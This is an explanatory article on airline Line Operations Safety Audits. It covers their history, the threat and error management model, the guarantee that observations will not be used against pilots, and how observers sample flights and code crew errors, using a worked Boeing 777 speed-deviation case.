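# Line Operations Safety Audits and how often pilots depart from procedure

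## Why airlines began observing ordinary flights

In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the cockpit on an airline's ordinary scheduled flights and records what the crew does, with a guarantee that nobody will use the notes against the pilots. The audits began in the United States in the 1990s. Most ordinary flights include some departure from what the airline prescribes or the crew intended. In *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, Merritt and Klinect (2006) pooled 4,532 observations from 25 audits and found at least one crew error on about 80 percent of flights. They helped develop the method and count errors broadly, including both misheard radio instructions and checklists skipped on purpose.

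Pilots commonly depart from procedure, but accidents are very rare. The airline industry learned about its pilots mainly from accidents, reports and examinations, so it had little idea how common these departures were.

### The rules a crew works by

Airlines have written rules, called standard operating procedures (SOPs), for how pilots do most tasks on the flight deck. A checklist is a list of items that the crew confirms at a set point, such as before takeoff. One pilot reads out each item, and the other checks it and answers. A callout is a short set phrase that a pilot says at a set moment, such as when passing a certain height during descent. In a cross-check (or cross-verification), one pilot confirms what the other has just entered into the autopilot or the navigation computer.

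The two pilots on a flight have different jobs. The captain commands and the first officer is second in command, but for each flight they also agree which of them will be the "pilot flying", who controls the aircraft's path by hand or through the autopilot. The other is the "pilot not flying", whom many airlines now call the pilot monitoring. This pilot typically works the radio, reads the checklists and watches what the pilot flying does. Much of the protection in the system comes from this monitoring.

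A departure from procedure can be very small. Merritt and Klinect's examples include a checklist recited from memory, an omitted callout on approach, and a pilot flying who changes an automation setting that the other pilot should have changed. Some rules come from the regulator rather than the airline. The American "sterile cockpit" rule, which a crew can break on every flight for years without passengers noticing, forbids non-essential activity, including chatting, during taxi, takeoff and landing, and in other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise.

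### What the older sources of information left out

The longest argument for observing ordinary flights is in *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport. The argument works mostly by elimination, going through the ways airlines already learned about their crews.

Accident investigators start from a known disaster and work backwards until they find an action that turned out badly. They know it was a bad decision because they know how the flight ended, which the crew did not know at the time. They also have few accidents to study. The NTSB noted that the industry was "extremely safe" in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), which covered thirteen years of major crew-related accidents.

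The more serious problem with crash investigations is that they do not show how often crews depart from procedure on flights that end safely. Suppose investigators find skipped checklist items in half of crashes. That would be a strong warning sign if crews skipped items on one flight in a thousand, but it would mean almost nothing if they skipped items on every second flight. Nobody can tell these cases apart by studying only crashes. ICAO compared accident investigation to an autopsy, which reveals a disease but not how many living people have it. ICAO also acknowledged that audits cannot replace investigations, because without accidents to study nobody would know which behaviours to call unsafe.

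Incident reports come earlier in the chain, and there are many more of them. American airlines collect them from their pilots through voluntary schemes such as the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). But pilots can report only what they notice and think worth reporting. Crews develop shortcuts around clumsy procedures, and because the shortcuts work, they become normal practice. ICAO borrowed the phrase "normalization of deviance" for this and concluded that pilots don't report what they consider normal. According to ICAO, surveys of pilots share the weaknesses of reports because they mostly collect perceptions.

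Airlines also examine their crews. In a simulator session, an instructor sets the crew problems and watches them; on a line check, an examining pilot rides along on a normal flight and judges the crew. Klinect told AINonline (2018) that such observation was great at identifying proficiency and training issues. But pilots who know they are being examined fly by the book. A simulator also has no passengers waiting for a connection, so it lacks the pull between punctuality and caution that shapes real decisions. A good result is evidence that the crew can follow the procedures, but it doesn't show whether they do so when they are running late in bad weather.

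The developers of LOSA thought an examiner's presence had a large effect on how crews behaved, and Merritt and Klinect wrote of crews putting on an "angel performance". Even so, examiners still see lapses. In 1987 ten inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, which can punish pilots, rode in the cockpits of 116 Delta Air Lines flights over five weeks. They saw crews push back from the gate with passengers still standing in the aisle and make public-relations announcements below 10,000 feet, the Los Angeles Times reported in *FAA Faults Delta Pilots, Cites Lapses of Discipline in Cockpit*. A follow-up a year later found improvement but also some of the same deficiencies, according to the newspaper's *Post-Crash Survey Faults Delta for Continued Cockpit ‘Lapses’*. An observer whom pilots fear probably sees fewer lapses than occur on normal flights, but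 still sees many.

Flight data monitoring, which Americans call Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), avoids the problem of the observer. Analysts search recorder data from routine flights for moments when the aircraft exceeded a limit, such as a descent that was too steep close to the ground. The data are reliable and plentiful, but they concern the aircraft. Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999) wrote in *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations* that such data show what happens but not why. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data On Threats and Errors* (2005), Daniel Maurino, who coordinated ICAO's human factors programme, pointed out that an airline has to have a bad approach before the system captures anything. Analysts therefore never learn of a harmless missed callout, because it does not disturb the flight path.

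An observer in the cockpit can record a missed callout, the hurried conversation before it and the lack of any consequence. However, *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), an FAA advisory circular for airlines, estimates that one audit takes 6 to 12 months from planning to report and recommends repeating it every three years, whereas flight-data monitoring (FOQA) and pilot reporting (ASAP) run daily. An observer also cannot see what a pilot was thinking, which a pilot's own report may reveal. The FAA therefore proposed that airlines use each method to follow up on the others' findings. For example, if pilots reported trouble at an airport, the airline would send observers there, and if the observers found many poor approaches, it could set new limits and track them with flight-recorder data until the next audit.

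### When it began

Published accounts date the start of LOSA to 1991, 1994, 1996 or 2001, largely because they count different events as the start.

The observations grew out of crew resource management (CRM) training, which airlines began teaching around 1980, at first under the name cockpit resource management. CRM teaches crews to use every person, instrument and piece of information available to them, and the courses covered skills such as leadership, sharing out work and speaking up when a colleague makes a mistake. They took days of each pilot's time, but airlines didn't know whether they changed anything. Robert Helmreich, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, addressed this question in a January 1989 talk, which he and his co-workers published as Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990), *How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training*. His group had designed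 a research form for rating crews' teamwork, the Line/LOS Checklist, whose first version Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) dates to 1990.

According to both ICAO and the FAA's own history of the programme, the Texas group began developing the method in 1991 with FAA money. Delta became the first airline to ask for it in 1994. It had just built a new CRM course, and its managers wanted to know whether pilots used the lessons in everyday flying. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, a short 2003 history by Klinect, Murray and colleagues, describes what followed. For three months, a mixed team of airline and university observers rode on regular flights, wrote a narrative of each phase of flight and rated the crew on leadership, communication, workload and monitoring. A letter told the pilots beforehand that these were not check rides and that all data would go straight to the university.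 The history puts the number of observations at over 450, while Helmreich elsewhere gave 480.

Other airlines copied Delta over the next two years, including American, TWA and US Airways. The observers found that teamwork in real cockpits was quite different from teamwork in training departments. ICAO wrote that more than ten airlines had held audits by the early 1990s. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own count, which is safer to rely on. As late as 1999, Helmreich and colleagues counted eight audits in all, covering more than 3,500 flights.

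These early audits rated teamwork, which revealed little about whether crews followed their SOPs or about the weather, traffic and breakdowns they were dealing with. The Texas group and Continental Airlines therefore rebuilt the observation form around the problems crews met and the errors they made. Merritt and Klinect date the first audit of this new kind to Continental in 1996, as do Klinect and colleagues, who write that the name LOSA came in with the change. If so, Delta's study was a forerunner that was only later called a LOSA. That might also explain why ICAO counted only about 2,000 flights in the LOSA archive in 2002, fewer than the researchers had observed by 1999, since the teamwork audits were presumably left out.

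Two sources date the Continental work later than 1996. The FAA says the collaboration started in 1997, and the Flight Safety Foundation calls Continental's 2000 audit the first systemwide one on the new model. Perhaps the 1996 audit covered only part of the airline, but the developers used it as the baseline for the 2000 audit, so 1996 is the most reasonable starting date.

ICAO endorsed LOSA in 1999 as its primary tool for developing countermeasures to human error. LOSA's developers attribute ICAO's interest to the method's success at Continental, but the endorsement came a year before Continental's follow-up audit, so it cannot have rested on that result. In March 2001 Cathay Pacific hosted a "LOSA Week" in Hong Kong, after which, according to ICAO, the method was first "operationally deployed". The same year Klinect set up the LOSA Collaborative, a private organisation that runs audits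 paid for by the airlines. He told the Flight Safety Foundation that the FAA kept cutting its funding and had wanted to pay only for work with American carriers. ICAO published its LOSA manual in 2002, and the FAA issued its circular in April 2006. Under the circular, LOSA is voluntary, and airlines do not need approval to run an audit or have to show the FAA the results. By the end of 2006 the LOSA archive held more than 5,500 observations from 28 airlines.

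### Threats, errors and undesired aircraft states

The Continental work produced the threat and error management model, and nearly every LOSA figure depends on its definitions.

A threat is an event outside the crew's influence that complicates the flight and needs managing. Examples include thunderstorms, faulty equipment and other people's mistakes, such as a dispatcher's wrong fuel figure. An error is an action or omission by the crew that departs from what the crew or the airline intended or expected. Unlike in everyday English, the term also covers knowingly breaking a rule, which the model calls intentional noncompliance. An undesired aircraft state is a position, speed, attitude or configuration that results from the crew's actions and clearly reduces the safety margin. A mismanaged error is one that leads to such a state or to another error.

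Suppose a controller tells a crew, a few minutes before landing, to use runway 26L instead of the one they had prepared for. This late change is a threat. One pilot, hurrying, selects the approach for the parallel runway, 26R, which is an error. The airline's procedure requires the other pilot to verify the entry, but he glances at the screen and misses the mistake, which is another error. The autopilot now steers towards 26R, so the aircraft is in an undesired state. The wrong entry counts as mismanaged, and so does the threat, because it led to an error. Merritt and Klinect, who use the 26L and 26R mix-up as a teaching example, advise the crew to disconnect the autopilot, fly to the correct runway by hand, and work out what went wrong later.

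Whether an error counts as "mismanaged" depends on its consequences. If neither pilot notices a wrong setting and by luck nothing comes of it, the error does not count as mismanaged. An audit's share of mismanaged errors therefore partly reflects how well the system tolerates errors.

The categories of error have also changed. In 1999, Helmreich and colleagues sorted errors into five types: intentional noncompliance, procedural slips, miscommunication, lack of skill or knowledge, and poor discretionary decisions. By 2006, Merritt and Klinect sorted them into aircraft handling, procedural and communication errors, and counted a failure to cross-check as procedural whether or not it was intentional. Breakdowns by type from the 1990s and the 2000s therefore cannot be compared directly.

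Observers record errors even when they have no consequences. If the second pilot had spotted 26R on the screen and corrected it, the crew would have landed normally. The recorders would have flagged nothing, and probably neither pilot would have thought the error worth reporting, but the observer would still have written it down.

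## Assuring crews that nothing observed will be used against them

Pilots who normally miss callouts may make them when an observer is sitting behind them, leaving the observer no error to record. According to Klinect and colleagues, this was the Texas researchers' greatest worry when they prepared the first audit at Delta. They responded by promising not to use the notes against pilots, which is known as the non-jeopardy guarantee.

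The developers later set out this promise and the rules around it as ten "operating characteristics", each of which guards against a particular way an audit can fail. ICAO doesn't count an audit that lacks them as a LOSA, while the FAA only recommends that airlines follow all ten.

| Characteristic | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Observation only on regularly scheduled flights | Observers recording the extra stress of line checks and training flights |
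| Joint sponsorship by management and the pilots' association | Pilots suspecting managers of spying on them, and managers ignoring the results |
| Voluntary participation | Unwilling crews putting on a show |
| Anonymous, confidential and non-disciplinary data | Managers tracing an error to a pilot |
| A form designed around safety | Notes that analysts cannot compare or use |
| Trusted and trained observers | Wary crews and inconsistent records |
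| A trusted data holder | Single observations circulating in the airline |
| Checking of the data by airline experts | Counting as an error something that the airline's manual never required |
| Targets for improvement | A long report with no clear priorities |
| Feedback to pilots | Pilots deciding that nothing came of the audit and resisting the next one |

Klinect and colleagues say that five of LOSA's ten characteristics build trust in the process: anonymity, voluntary participation, joint sponsorship, trusted observers and feedback. In the conference talk *IFALPA's view on LOSA*, Arroyo-Landero (2004), representing the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), said that six protect pilots but did not list them. The sixth is probably the trusted data holder. Most of the others concern the quality of the data, which depends on how observers train and how analysts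 check their records.

### Getting the pilots' agreement

ICAO and the FAA both tell airlines not to start an audit unless the pilots' association endorses it. The LOSA Collaborative refuses to work for an airline without a signed agreement, which usually states that the data will be anonymous and confidential, that the observations are not check rides, and that nobody will use them to discipline pilots. An airline without a union needs the support of some other group that represents its pilots.

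The union's signature matters because pilots who fear management put little trust in its promises. A union that has signed the agreement has an interest in making the airline keep its word and the power to cause trouble if it doesn't. According to ICAO, a union that has sponsored an audit can also press management to act on what it finds.

Managers and union representatives then sign a letter to every pilot. The FAA wants it sent at least a month before the first observation, with a reminder a week before, while ICAO accepts two weeks. Observers carry copies in case a crew has doubts. The FAA also wants the letter to tell pilots that they may turn an observer away, which is one of the main protections. But the sample letter in the FAA's own circular leaves this out and ends by thanking pilots for their "unfailing cooperation".

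A letter does not guarantee that pilots have read it, let alone understood it. Klinect and colleagues suggest checking by asking random pilots in the crew room whether they have heard of LOSA and what it is for. They found that doubt about the audit's purpose was a major source of mistrust, especially at airlines new to it.

The FAA advises airlines to wait at least a year after a major accident or incident before starting an audit. This protects the quality of the data, since pilots are unusually sensitive to observation after such an event and less likely to fly as they normally do.

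### How the observer behaves

At the aircraft, the observer asks the pilots for permission and then walks away so that they can talk it over. If they exercise their right to refuse, the observer finds another flight and asks no questions.

Observers travel as passengers or extra persons on the flight deck and are never part of the operating crew, so they have no responsibility for the flight. They make brief notes in a pocket notebook and fill in the form afterwards, because steady writing behind the pilots would unsettle them. Crews often ask after landing how they did, and the FAA tells observers to politely decline to answer, since giving an opinion would put them in the role of examiner.

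The choice of observers also affects how much crews trust the audit. In the method that the LOSA Collaborative endorses, management and the union each list acceptable people, and only those on both lists are asked to take part. Most should be ordinary line pilots from the airline. But the rules do not exclude instructors and examining pilots, and the FAA's sample letter warns crews that some observers may be examiners. They may not act as examiners during the audit.

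The hardest rule for observers concerns when to speak. The FAA allows them to interrupt only if they think the flight is in serious and immediate danger. It suggests they think of themselves as guests in another airline's cockpit, who would politely point out a safety concern but wouldn't correct the crew's habits. Klinect and colleagues give a looser rule, that observers must know when to speak up about a safety concern, and say that training covers this at length until everyone is comfortable with it.

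Under either version, a qualified pilot may watch a colleague skip a checklist item and say nothing. This is uncomfortable, but the silence leaves the crew no worse off than if they had flown without an observer. If observers corrected every lapse, crews would soon start flying to please them, and the observers would stop seeing lapses.

### Keeping names out of the records

Observers do not write down names, flight numbers or dates. They alone know whom they watched, and they may not discuss a crew's behaviour even with other observers. The airline presents its results for a whole fleet or for the whole company.

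The forms go to someone the pilots trust. At first this was the University of Texas, and later it was often the LOSA Collaborative. If an airline runs its own audit, management and the union can instead jointly choose one person to receive all the forms. The FAA suggests using an outside analyst if pilots doubt that the airline will be objective.

A form without names can still identify the crew. The example in ICAO's manual describes a late departure from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles in a Boeing 757. Both pilots were based in Pittsburgh. The captain had 35 years of airline experience, and the first officer had been flying the 757 for a month. The form also includes the observer's employee number. Anybody with the crew schedules for those weeks could probably work out who the pilots were.

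Managers do get to read about individual flights, so it matters who holds the forms. The developers give airlines a log of every threat and error, along with the observers' narratives. The FAA expects managers to want some of these narratives and gives this as a reason for insisting that identifying details be removed. Whoever prepares the narratives therefore has to remove anything that would identify a crew, such as an unusual combination of route and experience.

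Anonymity also protects crews when managers have made no firm promise not to punish them, because it is hard to punish a pilot whose name is missing from the data. ICAO admits that some airlines are uneasy about making that promise, and says they must at least agree to keep the data confidential and de-identified. It nevertheless says that an airline should never discipline a crew for mistakes on an observed flight.

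### Why one punishment could end the programme

ICAO expects that if an airline ever used an observation to discipline a pilot, its pilots would most probably never accept LOSA again. The FAA similarly warns of irreparable damage to the credibility of the whole safety programme.

These warnings are justified because pilots cannot know what managers intend and have to judge the promise by how the airline has behaved so far. A single punishment would show that the promise was false, even if a hundred audits without one had made it believable. Crews would then refuse observers or, worse, accept them and follow procedure more strictly than usual. The airline would have trouble telling these flights from ordinary good ones, and might conclude that its problems had gone away.

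The published record contains no case of a pilot being disciplined because of a LOSA observation. ICAO wrote in 2002 that the Texas group had made over 6,000 observations and that nobody had used any of them to discipline a pilot. Klinect and colleagues made the same claim a year later for more than 2,200 LOSA flights, "to the knowledge of The LOSA Collaborative". The larger number presumably includes the early teamwork audits. Both claims come from organisations that promote or run the audits, and these organisations would not necessarily hear about a quiet reprimand. But a pilot punished in this way would have had good reason to tell the union, which would have had good reason to protest publicly.

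Crews' refusals to be observed give an earlier warning of distrust. Klinect and colleagues report that there are typically few, if any, and that a high number should lead to the immediate suspension of the audit. The FAA also treats many refusals as a sign that pilots do not trust the airline. Neither gives a threshold. Few refusals don't necessarily mean that crews trust the airline, because refusing a colleague in person is awkward, and some distrustful crews probably agree and then fly more carefully than usual.

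### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee is an agreement between an airline and its pilots, so it cannot by itself bind a court, a prosecutor or an accident investigator. Pilots' representatives saw this gap early. Arroyo-Landero told the 2004 conference that IFALPA fully supported LOSA but that it was essential to consider the "legal, regulatory and contractual framework" around an audit. He called a recent ICAO assembly resolution the necessary first step towards such protections, which implies that they were not yet complete. IFALPA was then drafting its own policy for all types of audit and hoped to adopt it the following April.

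That policy was meant to stop anyone from using the results against pilots or their employers. An airline that keeps a report on how often its crews skip checklists would not want opposing lawyers to get it after a crash.

Regulators can punish pilots as well. Airlines do not have to show the FAA their results, so in practice the agency does not get the observations. But the FAA's circular contains no promise about the agency's own enforcement, and it does not mention courts or accident investigators. ICAO advises airlines to inform their regulator before an audit, partly as a courtesy.

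The guarantee would be hardest to keep after an accident on an observed flight. Investigators would know who the pilots were, so anonymous forms would offer no protection, and an observer who survived would be an important witness. National law determines how far a court or an investigator could demand the observer's notes or testimony. For an ordinary flight, the strongest protection against outside demands is probably that nobody wrote down the pilots' names, although the observer might still remember them.

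### Whether crews fly normally in front of an observer

The best evidence that the guarantee works comes from a 2013 talk by Klinect, reported in *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013). By then the LOSA Collaborative had more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines, and observers had recorded at least one deliberate departure from procedure on 49 percent of the flights. Some crews discussed breaking a procedure before doing it, with the observer sitting behind them.

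One of his cases involved a Boeing 777 on approach. Air traffic control told the crew to maintain 160 knots, but the captain told the first officer to ignore this so that the aircraft would be stable earlier, and the crew selected 126 knots. The first officer offered to set 160, but the captain refused and never told the controller. A captain would be unlikely to do this in front of someone they believed could end their career.

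Such cases show that some crews take the guarantee seriously, but not that most crews fly as they would alone. The inspectors who rode with Delta's pilots in 1987, and who could punish people, also saw plenty of lapses. And pilots no longer think of many departures as wrong. Klinect called running a checklist from memory "a classic", and a pilot who does it every day may not think to hide it.

A better test would compare the same airline's flights with and without an observer. Flight recorders come closest because they run on every flight. ICAO describes an airline where observers found that 34.2 percent of approaches fell outside the audit's limits in 1996 and 13.1 percent in 1998, after the airline had changed its procedures and training. The airline's recorder data showed a similar decline, which is decent evidence that crews had improved and hadn't merely learned to behave for observers.

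It is weaker evidence about how much observers influence crews. ICAO does not give the recorder figures, so its account does not show whether approaches were worse on flights without an observer. If crews flew somewhat better under observation in both years, the decline would look much the same. Approaches also depend heavily on skill and air traffic control, so pilots cannot improve them for an observer as easily as they can improve callouts, which recorders do not capture.

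In *Factors Affecting LOSA Data Quality*, Lee and Lee (2023) asked 122 pilots at one South Korean airline under what conditions they would fly an observed flight with the same concentration as usual. The pilots answered on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much so), with 3 as neutral.

- Pilots who trusted the promises of confidentiality and no punishment would fly much as usual: average 4.1.
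- They would fly more normally with an observer who had never been a manager or examiner than with one who had: 4.98.
- They would fly more normally if the union ran the audit than if the airline's safety department did: 4.9.
- They would fly more normally if a joint body of airline and union ran it than if the safety department did: 4.1.

On the question about examiners, 121 of the 122 pilots must have chosen the highest score, given the average and variance that Lee and Lee report. This counts against letting examiners serve as observers, even if they promise to set aside their usual job for a few weeks. Lee and Lee also point out that a pilot who knows little about LOSA may assume from the word "audit" that it is another kind of examination.

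The survey has serious limits, however. Lee and Lee acknowledge that they measured what pilots expected of themselves and did not watch flights. They opened the questionnaire by explaining the guarantee, which may have influenced the answers. They also did not ask how pilots would fly if they distrusted the promise, so the 4.1 is not evidence that trust made any difference. The preference for observers who are not examiners is more believable because that question compared two situations.

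### Which way the errors probably run

Most of the likely distortions make crews look better than they are. Pilots who know they are being watched will probably read the checklist more carefully. The effect should be strongest for deliberate departures, which a pilot can choose not to make. Extra concentration would also help prevent accidental ones, such as a slip of the finger on the autopilot panel, but to a lesser extent. LOSA figures may therefore understate deliberate departures more than accidental ones.

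An observer could also cause errors, for example by distracting the crew with conversation. This is partly why observers must be unobtrusive, and the effect is probably small by comparison.

Refusals, like good behaviour under observation, most likely make departures look rarer than they are, since crews with something to hide have more reason to refuse. Even if 5 percent of crews refused and every one of them would have deliberately broken a procedure, the true share of flights with a deliberate departure would be just under 52 percent, compared with the 49 percent that observers recorded. If 20 percent refused, the share would be about 59 percent on the same extreme assumption, but an audit with that many refusals should have stopped. As long as refusals are as rare as the developers report, changed behaviour among the crews who accept is the larger worry.

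Whole airlines can also be missing from the archive, and no such calculation is possible for them. An airline should not hold an audit if its pilots' association refuses. The archive therefore leaves out the airlines where pilots and managers trust each other least. Their crews may or may not follow procedures less closely than other crews.

Trust can also change between one audit and the next. Klinect and colleagues found that pilots resist less once they have seen an audit's results and management's plans, which makes them more likely to behave normally the next time. A second audit could therefore record more departures even though crews were flying exactly as before. If crews had improved, the figures could understate by how much.

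## Observing a flight and coding what the crew did

Even if every crew flew as usual in front of an observer, an audit's figures would depend on which flights the airline picked, what the observers noticed and how they coded it.

### Choosing the flights

Few airlines can observe every crew, so most observe only a sample. The FAA advises them to divide the observations among their fleets (a fleet is all of an airline's aircraft of one type) in proportion to daily departures. Each fleet should get at least 50 observations, spread over as many different crews as possible.

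The minimum can distort the proportions. Suppose an airline plans 300 observations, and its three fleets make 60, 30 and 10 percent of its flights. The fleets would get 180, 90 and 30 observations. Thirty is below the minimum, so the airline adds 20 for the smallest fleet, which now makes up almost 16 percent of the sample. If that fleet's crews depart from procedure more often than the others, a simple average over all 320 observations will make departures from procedure look more common than they are. Analysts can correct for this by weighting each fleet by its share of flights, a step the FAA does not mention.

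ICAO sets a lower minimum and counts crews instead of flights. It recommends observing about 50 randomly selected crews for a large fleet and about 30 for a smaller one, and says airlines should treat fewer than 25 as case studies. Two flights with the same pilots count as one crew, presumably because the second mostly shows the same habits. ICAO calls data from 50 crews "statistically valid", though a sample that size still leaves a wide margin of error.

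An airline can also aim an audit at a known problem, such as one difficult airport, for which ICAO suggests at least ten flights in and out. The airline then learns little about the rest of its operation. The FAA considers a broad sample effective for a first audit, but the chapter of ICAO's manual based on US Airways' experience warns against tackling too much at once.

### Choosing and training the observers

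The FAA recommends 10 to 15 flights per observer and no more than two a day, because writing up each flight takes a long time. An audit of 150 domestic flights therefore needs at least ten observers. Four years earlier, ICAO had suggested that four observers could cover 100 flights, about twice as many per observer.

The FAA wants the airline's own pilots to observe fleets other than theirs so that they look at the whole operation and not the fine detail. However, these pilots know the observed fleet's procedures less well, so they may record an error where no rule exists or overlook a real one. Later checks can remove false errors but can't recover missed ones.

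Typically 10 to 20 percent of the observers are pilots who have worked on audits at other airlines. They notice problems that the airline's own people have stopped seeing. The FAA compares them to a control group, since the airline can check its own observers' records against theirs. If the outsiders record many more errors per flight, the insiders may be overlooking shortcuts that they take themselves. Some airlines may use only outsiders. According to TACG's *Airline LOSA*, the consultancy's own observers can conduct every observation. Such a team isn't attached to the airline's habits, but it has to learn the airline's procedures from scratch.

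Training takes about two days according to ICAO and two to three according to the FAA, while Merritt and Klinect describe five days for audits with the LOSA Collaborative. Observers review the manuals, learn the form and practise on written cases. The FAA's circular includes three of these:

- Ground staff load 2,000 pounds less fuel than the captain asked for, and the first officer notices. This is one threat, which the crew handled.
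- A first officer runs the descent checklist from memory, against procedure. The captain notices and ignores it, and every setting turns out to be correct. This is one error with no consequences.
- A captain lets the speed fall 15 knots below the minimum in a turn before the first officer points it out. This is one error and one undesired aircraft state.

Observers take a test and then make one or two trial observations, which the audit's coordinator reviews with each observer individually. If the written account lacks detail, a trainer helps the observer remember what is missing. If the observer has forgotten too much, the coordinator discards the observation and sends the observer out again. Some trainees never reach the standard, so the FAA suggests training more people than the audit needs.

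### Writing up the flight

The main product of an observation is a written narrative of each phase of the flight. ICAO's specimen form, for the late flight from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles, shows how detailed it can be. Before departure the captain was friendly but rushed, and his casual conversation kept interrupting a first officer who was new to the aircraft and falling behind. The crew hurried its checklists. The crew did far better on the descent. When a controller changed the runway, the captain had the first officer concentrate on flying while he reprogrammed the flight computer and checked everything again.

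The FAA tells observers to write too much rather than too little. It expects first-time observers to forget some of the codes, and an analyst can correct a wrong code if the narrative describes what happened.

Observers using the ICAO form rate skills such as monitoring and workload management from 1 (poor) to 4 (outstanding), although the FAA maintains that observers only record events and never evaluate crews. On the specimen flight, the observer gave the crew a 1 for monitoring before takeoff. The ratings are separate from the errors. Under ICAO's rules, a weak briefing earns a low rating but is an error only if it breaks a rule or increases the risk.

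The observer also interviews the pilots during a quiet part of the flight. The questions include how closely other crews follow standard procedures and, if they don't, why. This lets pilots explain departures from procedure without admitting to their own.

### Coding an error

For each error, the observer records its type, who made it, who caught it, how the crew responded and the outcome. In 2002 ICAO had three codes for the response. A crew "traps" an error by noticing it and dealing with it before it has consequences. It "exacerbates" an error by noticing it but letting it lead to something worse. It "fails to respond" if it ignores the error or never notices it. The outcome is recorded as inconsequential, another error or an undesired aircraft state.

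The observer on the specimen flight recorded five errors:

| What happened | Type | Who caught it | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer did not set the markers that show key takeoff speeds | Procedural | Nobody | Failed to respond | Another error |
| First officer skipped the checklist item that would have revealed this | Procedural | Nobody | Failed to respond | Inconsequential |
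| First officer called for the flaps to come up too early | Procedural | Captain | Trapped | Inconsequential |
| Crew did not cross-check several altitude changes | Intentional noncompliance | Both pilots | Failed to respond | Inconsequential |
| First officer let the aircraft drift and landed left of the centreline | Proficiency | Both pilots | Trapped | Undesired aircraft state |

Even this model form contains mistakes. It codes the last error as trapped, which by ICAO's definition means it had no consequences, but the observer called the error mismanaged in the comment beside it. The form also records that nobody caught the missed checklist item, although the observer commented that the first officer caught it during the takeoff roll. If such mistakes got into an official example, they are probably common on forms that pilots fill in after a long day of flying.

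The error types changed within a few years. ICAO's 2002 manual kept the five from 1999, including intentional noncompliance. Proficiency errors came from a lack of skill or knowledge. Operational decision errors were unnecessarily risky choices that no rule covered, such as flying an approach through known wind shear (a sudden change in wind) when the crew could have broken off the landing.

For most of these types, the observer had to guess why the crew had gone wrong. ICAO's code book had one code for deliberately failing to cross-check an autopilot setting and another for the same failure as a procedural slip. It also listed omitted callouts, checklists and briefings under both types. Before choosing a type, an observer who saw a pilot skip a briefing had to decide whether the pilot had done so on purpose.

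By 2006 Merritt and Klinect used three types of error, which mostly describe what the crew did. Aircraft handling errors concern the aircraft's direction, speed and configuration. Procedural errors are departures from regulations, manuals and SOPs. Communication errors are misunderstandings between the pilots or with people outside the cockpit. Intentional noncompliance became a separate label that could apply alongside a type. Under this scheme the missed altitude checks on the specimen flight would be a procedural error with the intentional label, and the off-centre landing would be a handling error.

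This probably made the types more reliable, because an observer can see a crew land off the centreline but can only guess whether the crew lacked skill or was tired. But a training department that wants to know whether its airline's pilots lack knowledge must now look for the answer in the narratives.

### Inferring intent

Moving intent out of the list of types did not make it easier to judge. Observers don't ask pilots whether they meant to break a rule, because asking would make the observers seem like examiners, and some pilots would probably claim to have forgotten.

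In the 2013 talk that Werfelman reported, Klinect described two signs that observers use to identify intentional errors. Sometimes the crew discusses breaking the procedure. If not, observers look for repetition. If a crew misses the callout before levelling off four or five times in one phase of flight, they code the missed calls together as one intentional error. "It's not perfect, but it gets us close," Klinect said. The observer on ICAO's specimen flight also noted that the missed altitude checks were intentional because they had happened several times.

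When a pilot omits a call repeatedly, that is good evidence against a momentary slip, but the omission may still not be deliberate. The pilot may have misunderstood the procedure, or may have skipped the call for so long that he no longer thinks about it. Observers who treat all repeated omissions as deliberate will therefore count too many deliberate departures from procedure.

Observers will also miss deliberate departures that happen only once. A pilot who silently decides to skip an item looks the same as one who forgot it. Crews carry out many procedures, such as the takeoff briefing, only once per flight, so repetition can't reveal intent in those cases. This undercount is probably larger than the overcount, although neither Klinect's talk nor the manuals offer a way to measure either.

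Counting repeated omissions as one error also affects the average number of errors per flight. A crew that knowingly skips the same call five times is counted as making one error, so it looks better than a crew that forgets one call, selects a wrong radio frequency and mishears a controller, which is counted as making three. The share of flights with at least one deliberate departure avoids this problem, because each flight counts once however many calls the crew skipped.

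The repetition rule also makes a careless crew more likely to get the intentional label, because a crew that misses many calls is more likely to miss the same one repeatedly. The coding could therefore explain part of any link between deliberate departures and other errors.

### A worked example: the Boeing 777

The crew that ignored a controller's speed instruction was flying a Boeing 777-300ER at 2,800 feet, lined up on the radio beams that guide aircraft to the runway. The crew set a speed of 126 knots instead of the assigned 160 and extended the flaps to 30 degrees so that the aircraft would be stable by 1,500 feet.

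According to Werfelman, the observer classified this as "intentional speed deviation without ATC clearance/speed too low", where ATC means air traffic control. The wording corresponds to two entries in ICAO's 2002 code book, one for an error and one for an undesired aircraft state. Werfelman does not give the rest of the observer's entries, but ICAO's form and definitions suggest what they would be:

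| Entry on the form | Likely code |
|---|---|
| Phase of flight | Descent, approach and landing |
| Threat | Air traffic control command, mismanaged |
| Error | Speed deviation without clearance |
| Type | Intentional noncompliance |
| Who made it | Captain, or all crew members |
| Who caught it | All crew members |
| Response | Exacerbated |
| Outcome | Undesired aircraft state: speed too low |

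Intent is the easiest item to code here, because the captain announced what he was doing and overruled the first officer. If he had set 126 without saying anything, the observer would have had to choose between an intentional speed deviation and an unintentional one, which ICAO classed as a procedural error.

The speed is also simple to judge, because LOSA counts a deviation when an aircraft is more than 10 knots from its assigned speed, and this crew had selected a speed 34 knots below theirs. "Too low" here means lower than the controller's instruction, and nothing in the description suggests that the aircraft was close to stalling. Controllers assign speeds partly to keep aircraft apart, so an aircraft following at 160 knots would have closed in on the 777 without the controller knowing why.

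The crew's response is harder to code. They knew about the error and let it lead to an undesired state, which fits "exacerbated", but they also ignored it, which fits "failed to respond". The choice does not affect whether the error counts as mismanaged, which depends only on the outcome, as Klinect confirmed after Werfelman's article appeared.

The 2006 types would also have left some doubt about how to code the crew's error. It concerned the aircraft's speed, which makes it a handling error, but it also departed from a controller's instruction, which makes it procedural. An airline that codes it as handling might give the crew more practice at flying approaches, which they apparently did not need.

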